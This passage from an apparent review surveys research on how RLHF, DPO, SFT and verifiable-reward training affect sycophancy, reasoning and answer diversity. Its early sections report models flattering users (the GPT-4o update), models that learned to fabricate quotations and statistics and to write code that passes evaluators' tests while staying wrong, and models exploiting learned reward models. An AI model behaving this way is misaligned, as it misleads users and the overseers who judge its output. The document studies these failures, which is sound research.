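Agreeing with the user can make a model less accurate. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested the reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2 on replies to users who stated one of 266 misconceptions. A well-written reply that agreed with the user scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with a helpful explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher about 45% of the time.

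In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and launched the update. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term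 feedback.

This is strong evidence that approval can mislead a developer as well as a model. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the ratings alone, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish separate measurements of their effects. Users in the middle of a conversation may also rate responses differently from paid contractors, who have less reason to enjoy being agreed with.

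### Wrong answers that convince people

A polished argument for a false conclusion can be much harder to catch than flattery, which is fairly easy to recognise once someone looks for it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered two-option questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choices. One version learned from a reward model trained on general chat preferences, and another from a reward model trained on judgements of such arguments. In the second task, a model wrote programs, and the researchers rewarded those that passed the two easiest tests because their evaluators usually checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

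They recruited 35 people to judge the answers in three minutes each and 10 students to judge the programs in ten minutes each. RLHF hardly changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their output more often afterwards. The last two columns of the table show how often people approved of wrong output on problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong output approved before RLHF | Wrong output approved after RLHF |
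|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the reading questions, people were also completely certain that more of the wrong answers were correct. The trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. In one case it invented quotations with economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read but passed more of the tests that evaluators wrote. When the researchers instead rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often when they were wrong.

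The results for the reading questions have a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that training had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of questions were unanswerable. The reward models did not see the story at all. The language model could therefore learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

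Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model and added a chain of thought. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounted for most of the improvement. Even then, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen slightly when they reran the original set-up.

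They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions, although they found that the programming task also cut off about a third of its prompts. The original figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. They still show what can happen when the model cannot determine what is true and the reward cannot be based on it. Developers could face the same situation, without any mistake in their code, on a problem that nobody knows how to check.

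### Moving away from the range of human answers

Preference training can also make answers more conventional without making them less correct. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, tested this using only answers that people had written and voted on, from Reddit and StackExchange. They trained two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and gave each answer to a question the weight

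$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ is the answer's standardised preference score and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the scores count. Suppose a question has three answers with evenly spaced scores. When $\lambda$ is 0, each gets a third of the weight. When $\lambda$ is 1, the favourite gets 72%, the next 21% and the least popular 6%. When $\lambda$ is −1, the order reverses.

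The researchers then measured the probability that each trained model gave to human answers it had not seen. In all four combinations of model and dataset, this probability was lower with a $\lambda$ of 1 or −1 than with equal weights. It was also lower in all 40 runs in which the researchers shuffled the weights at random. Human taste determined which answers gained probability, but unequal weighting was enough to cause this drop in probability.

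Some such loss is almost unavoidable, because equal weights directly target the full range of human answers. That range includes careless and mistaken answers, so moving away from it may be an improvement. The study is good evidence that winning human approval and resembling people are different goals, but it doesn't measure originality.

DPO gave a more mixed result. When Yuan and colleagues first trained the models directly on human answers, applying DPO afterwards moved the generated answers away from human ones in all four cases. When they started from the unchanged chat models, DPO on the same human-written pairs moved the answers closer in three of the four cases, because the models were also learning from the text. Training directly on human answers brought length and variation closer to human levels, even on the site that the model had not trained on. This suggests that the chat models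 could still produce much of the variation missing from their answers.

### Does reasoning get worse?

The classic evidence that RLHF can reduce ability is the "alignment tax" that Ouyang and colleagues reported for InstructGPT, a drop in performance on some standard benchmarks after RLHF. A stronger KL penalty did not repair the losses. Adding pretraining updates reduced them, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation. One of the affected reading tests, DROP, requires counting and arithmetic, so the losses were not only in style.

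OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found no comparable decline. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%. After RLHF, though, the model's confidence was a less reliable guide to whether it was right. The exams also provide little evidence about long solutions or unfamiliar problems, and an average can hide declines on particular questions. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run, the average loss fell, but it was higher at the end for 27% of prompts.

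Safety tuning has reduced the reasoning performance of reasoning models, substantially in one study and slightly in another. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and found that their reasoning accuracy fell, especially when the examples were short refusals. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 selected examples that reasoned about safety before answering. Safety scores improved by 40% on average, while reasoning scores fell by 1.1%. These results show that the choice of examples matters, but because both studies used supervised fine-tuning, they don't isolate the effect of human ratings.

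By contrast, in the corrected reading experiment by Chandna and colleagues, training on a reward learned from general human preferences raised accuracy by 23 points. Together, these results don't support a general rule that RLHF damages reasoning. The damage depends on what the reward can detect and what else the training includes.

### What the remedies achieved

Controlling length works, but it often makes other results worse. On web questions, Singhal and colleagues rescaled the rewards during training and cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, with almost no loss in simulated preference. The same change in the dialogue setting reduced the win rate against ordinary RLHF to 41%. When they balanced the web-question data by length, the reward model stopped favouring long answers, but its accuracy in predicting preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Rafailov, Chittepu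 and colleagues found that a length correction for DPO did not prevent over-optimisation, which suggests that training also exploits features other than length.

A model that judges answers in place of people has its own biases. Song reports that such judges favour longer answers, the answer they see first, and answers from their own model family. Developers can adjust for length, swap the order of the answers and use a judge from another family.

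Rubrics judge answers against specific requirements instead of an overall impression. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) turned each instruction into a checklist and rewarded answers for meeting its items. This improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks tested, with gains of 4 and 6 points on two tests of following instructions. A checklist can only reward qualities that a person or model included in it, so it is less useful for recognising an unexpected idea.

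New ratings help with unfamiliar answers, because the reward model can learn from what the language model now writes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. If $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 2.72, using two rounds instead of one would raise the score from 1.36 to 2.30. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that every round works as well as the first. New ratings also would not correct a mistake that judges keep making. People with three minutes to check a long passage would probably approve many of the same persuasive wrong answers again.

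## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers as a comparison

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a natural comparison for SFT and RLHF because it removes the human input that critics object to. An automatic check sets the reward, so nobody writes example answers or chooses between two answers. If RLVR narrows a model as much as human ratings do, human taste can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the base model still learned from human text in pretraining.

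### A reasoning model trained without examples

The best-known test came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, without SFT. They left out human reasoning examples because they hypothesized that such examples introduce human biases and limit a model to the level of the people who wrote them, which keeps it from discovering better ways of reasoning that people don't use.

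The prompt asked only for a reasoning process followed by an answer. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and attempt $i$ received the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. A positive score makes an attempt more probable and a negative one makes it less so. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single success among 16 attempts scores 3.87 and each failure scores −0.26. With eight successes, the scores are 1 and −1. A rare success therefore gets a strong push, provided it turns up at all.

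The reward also checked that the model used the required layout. A fuller account, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen language models exploit them during large-scale training.

Average accuracy on AIME24 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% when the researchers took a majority vote over 16 answers. The model's reasoning grew longer, although the reward did not favor length. The model also checked its work and explored alternatives more often.

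R1-Zero is strong evidence that post-training can produce a good reasoner without any worked examples, but it doesn't show that human examples would have limited the model's reasoning. Testing that would require training a second model on human examples and then applying the same reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues also attribute much of the result to pretraining. They conclude that the base model already had substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power unlocked it.

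### Why the released model went back to examples and preferences

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. Because its training covered only reasoning tasks, it was also weak at writing and general questions. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company started again from the base model and used four stages:

1. SFT on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style.
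2. RLVR, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. SFT on a broader mix of reasoning and other tasks, including answers sampled from a model and filtered for quality.
4. Reinforcement learning that combined correctness checks with preference rewards.

The table shows scores for R1-Zero and for R1 after each training stage. CNMO 2024 is a Chinese school mathematics olympiad, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval uses a model to compare different answers to the same everyday requests.

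| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The model that scored 59.0 on AIME24 had been through SFT but had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so its score does not show that SFT did damage. SFT on a few thousand examples had raised the score substantially from the base model's 15.6. The finished R1 beat R1-Zero clearly at programming and slightly on AIME24, but scored about 9 points lower on the Chinese olympiad and 4 lower on the science questions. These deficits are only weak evidence that a more human style of reasoning hurts performance, because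 the two models also differed in the amount and content of their training.

The evidence about the language reward is more direct. This reward was based on the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. In a separate test, DeepSeek found that it slightly lowered performance, but kept it because people prefer readable reasoning.

DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked over-optimisation. These preferences came largely from a model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair of answers four times with the order shuffled. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs that had a clear winner and made sure that preferred and rejected answers were similar in length overall. The resulting reward model scored only the helpfulness of the final answer, not the reasoning. The AlpacaEval score rose by 25 points in this stage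 and no reasoning score in the table fell, though the continuing correctness checks may have prevented a drop.

### Many attempts at the same problem

We can't tell from one-attempt scores like these whether RLVR teaches a model new methods or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared RLVR models with their starting models, using pass@k at large values of k. For mathematics, the starting models were base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

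The RLVR models solved more problems than the base models when given one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its RLVR counterpart at 128 attempts.

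A model with that many attempts can sometimes guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model answered 25 of these questions correctly at least once and gave at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The RLVR model also answered 25 correctly at least once and gave at least one sound solution for 23.

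They concluded that RLVR raises the probability of solutions the base model can already produce but doesn't add new ones. They also found, in support of this, that the base model assigned high probability to the RLVR models' reasoning. Distillation, by contrast, often increased the number of problems a model could solve with many attempts. They attributed this to new reasoning patterns from the teacher.

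If RLVR mostly makes likely solutions more likely, a similar gain should be possible without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by sampling whole answers from a base model in proportion to their probability raised to a power. This is the same kind of sharpening as in the example of the three coffee jokes. Listing every possible answer is impossible, so the method repeatedly rewrites an answer from a random point onward and tends to keep the more probable version. With one attempt per problem, it nearly matched RLVR on MATH500 and beat it on a set of programming problems. It also did better than RLVR when both had several attempts.

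*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on a smaller scale. After RLVR, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 29 GSM8K problems that it had got wrong before, but the original model also solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In a related model, much of the early gain came from putting answers in the format the grader required. Accuracy measured regardless of format rose more slowly, from 30.0% to 40.8% over 2,000 further training steps, so longer training did improve the reasoning somewhat.

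These results explain why an RLVR model gains so much on a single attempt. They don't explain why it should *lose* problems that its base model can solve. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{1/\beta} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a problem before training and $q$ is the chance afterwards. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts becomes one that the trained model solves 69% of the time. A perfectly trained model would therefore beat its base model at any number of attempts. Losses must come from the ways real training departs from this ideal, such as learning from few samples or using the same parameters for every problem.

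### When the curves really cross

An apparent crossover can also be due to chance in sampling. Estimates for 100 and 101 attempts reuse almost exactly the same answers, so one unlucky batch can lower a long stretch of the curve. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, therefore counts a crossover as real only if the RLVR model is clearly ahead at some smaller number of attempts and clearly behind at some larger one, using a margin of error that holds for the whole curve at once.

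Yang first examined nine public RLVR models with answers limited to 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. Six, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence, visibly fell behind their starting models. Only one, a 7-billion-parameter model, met the criterion, by less than a tenth of a percentage point. No model met it after a correction for testing many models at once.

This makes the 2025 evidence for a general rule much weaker, but the losses may still have been real, because the tests often had little chance of detecting a small loss. For one model, ProRL-1.5B, Yang put that chance at 21% and estimated that raising it to 80% would take 8,000 problems instead of 1,000.

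The length limit also matters, because an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. With an 8,000-token limit, another RLVR model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, ran out on 12% of its answers, while its starting model ran out on 31%. On the same 1,000 problems, the two models' curves did not cross at 8,000 tokens, crossed without statistical support at 16,000, and crossed with support at 32,000, so the tight limit hid the RLVR model's weakness. In a programming test, a limit of only 2,000 tokens biased the results against two RLVR models, which looked worse than their starting model at every number of attempts.

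Yang then tested four models at the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data. The starting models had already learned long reasoning by distillation from DeepSeek-R1, so they were not strictly base models. The table shows each RLVR model's lead over its starting model, in percentage points.

| RLVR model | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts | Supported crossover |
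|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

So RLVR can reduce the range of problems a model solves, but doesn't always. The larger models may have avoided this because of their size or because their developers trained them differently. The losses are also much smaller than the gains in single-attempt accuracy, and only someone who can make dozens of attempts and recognise a right answer would notice them.

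### Solvable problems that get stuck

The loss came from a small group of problems. DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed all 128 attempts at 33 problems (about 3% of the total) that the starting model had solved at least once. Each also solved about a dozen that the starting model had not. Across all the pairs of models that crossed, roughly 2% to 3% of problems were lost in this way.

Training could improve results on one problem and worsen them on another that had been equally hard for the starting model. The starting model solved each of two AIME24 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

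Some apparent losses are due to chance. If a model's chance of solving a problem stays at 1 in 128 per attempt, it will fail 128 new attempts in a row 37% of the time. But chance can't explain all the losses. When Yang gave ProRL 4,352 attempts at each of 22 problems it had lost in an earlier test, ProRL still never solved 13 of them.

On the lost problems, the models kept repeating the same wrong answer. In the 32,000-token test, a single wrong answer made up more than half of all attempts, compared with about a third on similarly hard problems that the models could still solve. In half the cases, the repeated answer was also the starting model's most common wrong answer. Neither the length limit nor the grader caused these failures, since the models almost always finished their answers in the proper format.

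Yang attributes the outcome to how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model answers each of two problems correctly 10% of the time. On the first, its errors are spread evenly over 90 different answers, and on the second, they are all the same answer. If training has an effect like squaring each answer's probability and rescaling, the right answer rises to 53% on the first problem and falls to 1% on the second. The correctness reward works against this drop, but not on problems where the model never samples a right answer, or on new problems after training.

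The mistakes were hard to correct. Yang gave ProRL the opening of a correct solution to complete for nine of the problems. Openings of up to 128 tokens never led to a right answer. Even with 4,096 tokens, which in many cases was nearly the whole solution, it succeeded only 17% of the time, and it never solved five of the nine. On one probability problem, the model's output identified the overlap it needed to account for, then expressed doubt and returned to its usual wrong answer.

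These problems are closer to "lost" than "hidden" under the definitions used for the three explanations of failure, because neither thousands of attempts nor a strong hint was enough to solve most of them. A different prompt might still work.

### RLVR and SFT from the same starting point

Public models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of RLVR, so Yang also trained several versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four runs used RLVR on a pool of 8,000 problems, with different numbers of attempts per problem or a weaker KL penalty. One run used SFT on the 1,405 problems in the pool that came with reference solutions. The final test covered 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at the hard ones.

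With one attempt per problem, one of the RLVR runs beat the base model by 23 percentage points, and SFT beat it by 12. But all four RLVR runs fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still 10 to 17 problems behind at 4,096. SFT stayed ahead of the base model throughout and was 24 problems ahead at the end.

SFT's lead was statistically significant at every number of attempts. The evidence for the RLVR losses is weaker. Only one of the four runs met Yang's full criterion for a crossover, and at 4,096 attempts the margin of error for each run included zero.

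The models also differed in how varied their answers were. In a separate test with 256 attempts per problem, the base model gave an average of 18.2 distinct final answers, compared with 8.6 for SFT and about 4 for the RLVR runs. Less variety is fine when a problem has only one right answer, unless the model settles on a wrong one.

This is strong evidence against the view that training on examples narrows a model's range while training with automatic rewards widens it. The SFT run had an advantage because it trained on reference solutions to problems that the model might never have solved by itself, but supplying such solutions is the purpose of training on examples. The experiment used a small model and only about 100 updates per run, far fewer than the public RLVR models received, so the ranking could change with longer training.

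### Whether RLVR can build a new strategy

To study how a model solves problems, and not just how many it solves, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built an artificial task with known rules. They pretrained a small model from scratch on single steps that rewrite strings of letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". They then used RLVR to train the model to reduce a long string to a target letter, and limited its answers to 256 tokens. The ordinary step-by-step solutions to the harder problems didn't fit within that limit.

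The pretrained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts. After RLVR, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts by using valid shortcuts that did not appear in its pretraining data, such as turning "bae" straight into "a". For thousands of training steps, the model only got better at the basic moves. Then it used the shortcuts more often and began to reuse them across problems.

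The researchers also tried fine-tuning the model on its own successful solutions. This worked faster at first but levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. A solution can reach the right letter despite a faulty step, and fine-tuning trains the model to copy that step too. RLVR also trains on failed attempts, so it discourages steps that appear more often in them than in successful ones.

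To test whether the result carried over to a real language model, they had Qwen3-4B simplify logic circuits. Before RLVR, the model rarely solved circuits whose ordinary solution was too long, even with 1,024 attempts. After RLVR, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasingly difficult levels. It also correctly used a shortcut that neither its examples nor its RLVR problems had required.

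This is the best evidence here that RLVR can do more than choose among complete solutions the model already has. However, the new strategies were compressed versions of steps the model knew. They also depended on pretraining, since the shortcuts hardly developed when the pretraining data contained the same proportion of shortening steps but fewer in a row. The length limit created the need for shortcuts, so the experiment is weaker evidence about problems that require an unfamiliar idea.

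Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found no new strategies in a similar experiment, reported in *Select and Improve*. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do arithmetic with scrambled symbols. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to do by working forward. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easiest to do by working backward. The model learned one method or both from examples with two to five operations, and they then trained it with RLVR on problems with six to nine.

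| Methods in the examples | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both, chosen at random | 47.0% | 95.7% |

Models that had seen only one method never discovered the other and kept failing the problems that needed it. The model that had seen both quickly learned which to use for which problem. In another test, RLVR taught the model to solve longer chains of linked problems only if its examples had included some two-part chains.

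The two studies have conflicting results on whether a model can learn to combine skills through RLVR without being shown how. Training length may explain part of the difference. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran RLVR for 500 to 1,000 steps, while the shortcuts in the letter task began to spread only after about 5,000. The letter task also made the old method useless on hard problems, but a model that works only forward can still earn rewards on half the arithmetic problems.

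For a more natural test, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared solutions by Qwen3-14B-Base with those of a version they trained on mathematics with RLVR. Each model answered 240 questions 16 times, and a language model helped group the answers by their main approach. Of the RLVR model's 3,840 answers, 487 (12.7%) used an approach found in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, for example, all 16 base answers compared every pair of items, while 11 of the RLVR answers used a faster search.

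A route that doesn't appear in 16 of the base model's answers may still be one it sometimes takes. If the base model takes a route 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 answers will use it. For a route it takes 1% of the time, the chance is 85%. A second batch of 16 answers from the base model would probably also contain some routes missing from the first, and the share of such routes would be the right figure to compare with 12.7%. Cheng and colleagues show that a change in how often a model uses its existing strategies could produce their results.

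RLVR made some rare approaches common, but the number of distinct routes per question also fell, from 3.24 to 2.66. This can help or hurt when a model has many attempts. In most of the tests, especially in mathematics, the RLVR model solved fewer problems than its base model when each had 1,024 attempts per problem. But on a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RLVR raised the share solved within the same number of attempts from 34% to 51%.

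### How much of the narrowing comes from human data

In mathematics and programming, models can narrow without human examples or ratings. RLVR models concentrated on fewer answers and methods even though no person judged their style. Similarly, GX-Chen and colleagues' model settled on one of two equally rewarded numbers. In Yang's controlled runs, reinforcement learning narrowed the model more than SFT did. Replacing human judgement with a correctness check would therefore not prevent narrowing by itself.

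Fine-tuning on examples may even help widen the range of problems a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) noted that a model learns nothing from a problem under RLVR when every attempt fails. They found the problems at the edge of each model's ability, had a teacher model write solutions to about 20 of them, and fine-tuned the model on those solutions before continuing with RLVR. They did this three times. Across five models, ordinary RLVR lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while the combined method raised it by 9.8. The method also chose RLVR problems by difficulty, so the examples may not account for the whole gain, and a model wrote them. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that examples can only limit a model.

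Human data can still affect which answers a model keeps giving after training. A program that checks a number doesn't reward familiar phrasing, so typicality bias must enter through people, or through models that imitate their judgements. The RLVR experiments provide little evidence of how much that bias matters for stories or jokes, where many answers are acceptable and no program can check them. RLVR also doesn't always make open-ended answers more alike. Olmo 3 RL-Zero, an open model trained with RLVR directly from its base model, still gave varied answers.

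## Variety measured at each stage of training

Researchers can use Olmo 3 to see when in training a model's answers become more alike, because its developers released the base model, several RL-Zero models, and a copy saved after each stage of two longer training sequences. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 of these models, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summarising, story writing and questions about contested values.

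Earlier studies reached different conclusions about what reduces variety. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made summaries more alike, both for a single prompt and across prompts. But the same study found no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. Later work attributed narrowing in stories to DPO and narrowing in reasoning to SFT. Karouzos and colleagues argue that none of this work separated the effect of the training method from that of the data.

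### Counting different answers

Each model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the researchers compared only the final answers, not the reasoning before them. As in the tests of verbalized sampling, they converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The distance between two answers is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The main measure of variety is the average distance over all pairs of answers.

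The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. The researchers put the cosines for all pairs of $K$ answers into a square matrix, divided it by $K$ and found its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1. The score is

$$\text{Vendi score} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Suppose a model writes four bear stories. The score is 1 if all four are identical and 4 if they are all unrelated. Two copies each of two unrelated stories give eigenvalues of 1/2 and 1/2, a score of 2 and an average distance of 0.67. Three copies of one story and one unrelated story give eigenvalues of 3/4 and 1/4, a score of 1.75 and an average distance of 0.5. Real answers to the same prompt always have something in common, so scores stay far below the maximum. The base model's 16 answers had an average score of about 3.4, compared with about 1.8 for the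 finished Think and Instruct models.

All the models used the same randomness setting for sampling. The base model's average distance would have been 0.37 instead of 0.32 at the higher setting recommended for it, so the comparison slightly understates how varied the base model's output can be.

### Three routes from one base model

Olmo 3 Think is a reasoning model. Its developers first trained it with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then used DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, and then RLVR. Olmo 3 Instruct went through the same three stages but answers without a chain of thought. Its 2.2 million SFT examples came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO.

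The table shows how much the average distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's average distance. Each figure is the mean over the 15 tasks.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

These figures are weak evidence about the effects of human-written data, because models wrote much of the training data for Think and Instruct. GPT models also judged some of Instruct's preference pairs. Human taste could still have influenced the results through the teacher models, but training can remove most of a model's variety even if the developer hires no one to write or rate answers.

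RL-Zero kept its variety partly because its training changed the model little in other ways. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The one exception was an RL-Zero model trained for longer on programming. It solved 66.5% of the problems in HumanEval, the 164-problem test first used for Codex, while the base model solved fewer than 20%. Its HumanEval answers were still as varied overall as the base model's.

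### How much the data explain

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's sharp early loss of variety to its two teachers, whose answers probably resembled each other. They suggest that Instruct's broader sources delayed much of the loss until DPO.

The −38 for Instruct is relative to the base model, but Instruct's SFT began from the Think model that had already been through SFT. Instruct's SFT raised variety from 38% of the base model's level to 62%, with increases on 13 of the 15 tasks. This suggests that SFT doesn't always narrow a model.

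The broader data may not be the only reason for Instruct's greater variety, because Instruct also answered without reasoning first. When the researchers prevented the Think model from reasoning after SFT, the average distance between its summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.168 to 0.293. That is higher than the 0.268 for Instruct at the same stage, even though the Think model had not trained on the broader data. Removing the reasoning made much less difference on most other tasks. To isolate the effect of the sources, researchers would have to train the base model on each dataset separately, with answers in the same format.

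DPO removed about a tenth of Think's remaining variety and more than a third of Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think lost less because its answers were already so alike that there was little variety left to remove. The two models also had different preference data, which may explain part of the difference. On GSM8K, however, DPO raised Instruct's variety by 21% of the base model's level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

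Studies of other models also differ on which stage reduces variety most. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked models for one-word answers in 96 categories and found that SFT caused most of the loss of variety in two Olmo models and in Tülu 3, a tuned version of Llama 3.1. DPO and reinforcement learning had little further effect, though in Tülu 3 they slightly increased variety. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that DPO reduced variety in story writing much more than SFT did. Together with the Olmo 3 results, these findings suggest that a stage's effect depends on the task, the data and how much variety earlier stages have left.

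### Settling on one of the base model's habits

SFT seems to select from patterns that the base model already has. *The One-Word Census* identified the word that 105 released models chose most often in each category. When ranking about six popular answers, the base models already put that word first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, SFT did not put that word first in more categories, but it raised the top answer's share of the probability from 0.44 to 0.58.

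Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found something similar in 15 tasks that called for a random choice, such as picking a digit or rolling a die. They gave OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 each task with 100 different openings, from "drum roll" to "according to my calculations", and collected 2,000 answers for each opening. The numbers the base models gave most often changed with the opening. After SFT, each model gave nearly the same spread of answers whatever the opening, and that spread closely matched one its base model had produced for a particular opening.

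For these simple choices, DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly concentrated probability further on the answers that SFT had already made most likely. The main exception was choosing a number from 1 to 500, where there were too many possible answers for the method to work well.

### Variety that disappears with the errors

A model that stops making mistakes will usually give less varied answers, and this narrowing is useful. To separate it from harmful narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all 16 answers and again among only the correct ones, on six tasks with answers that a program can check.

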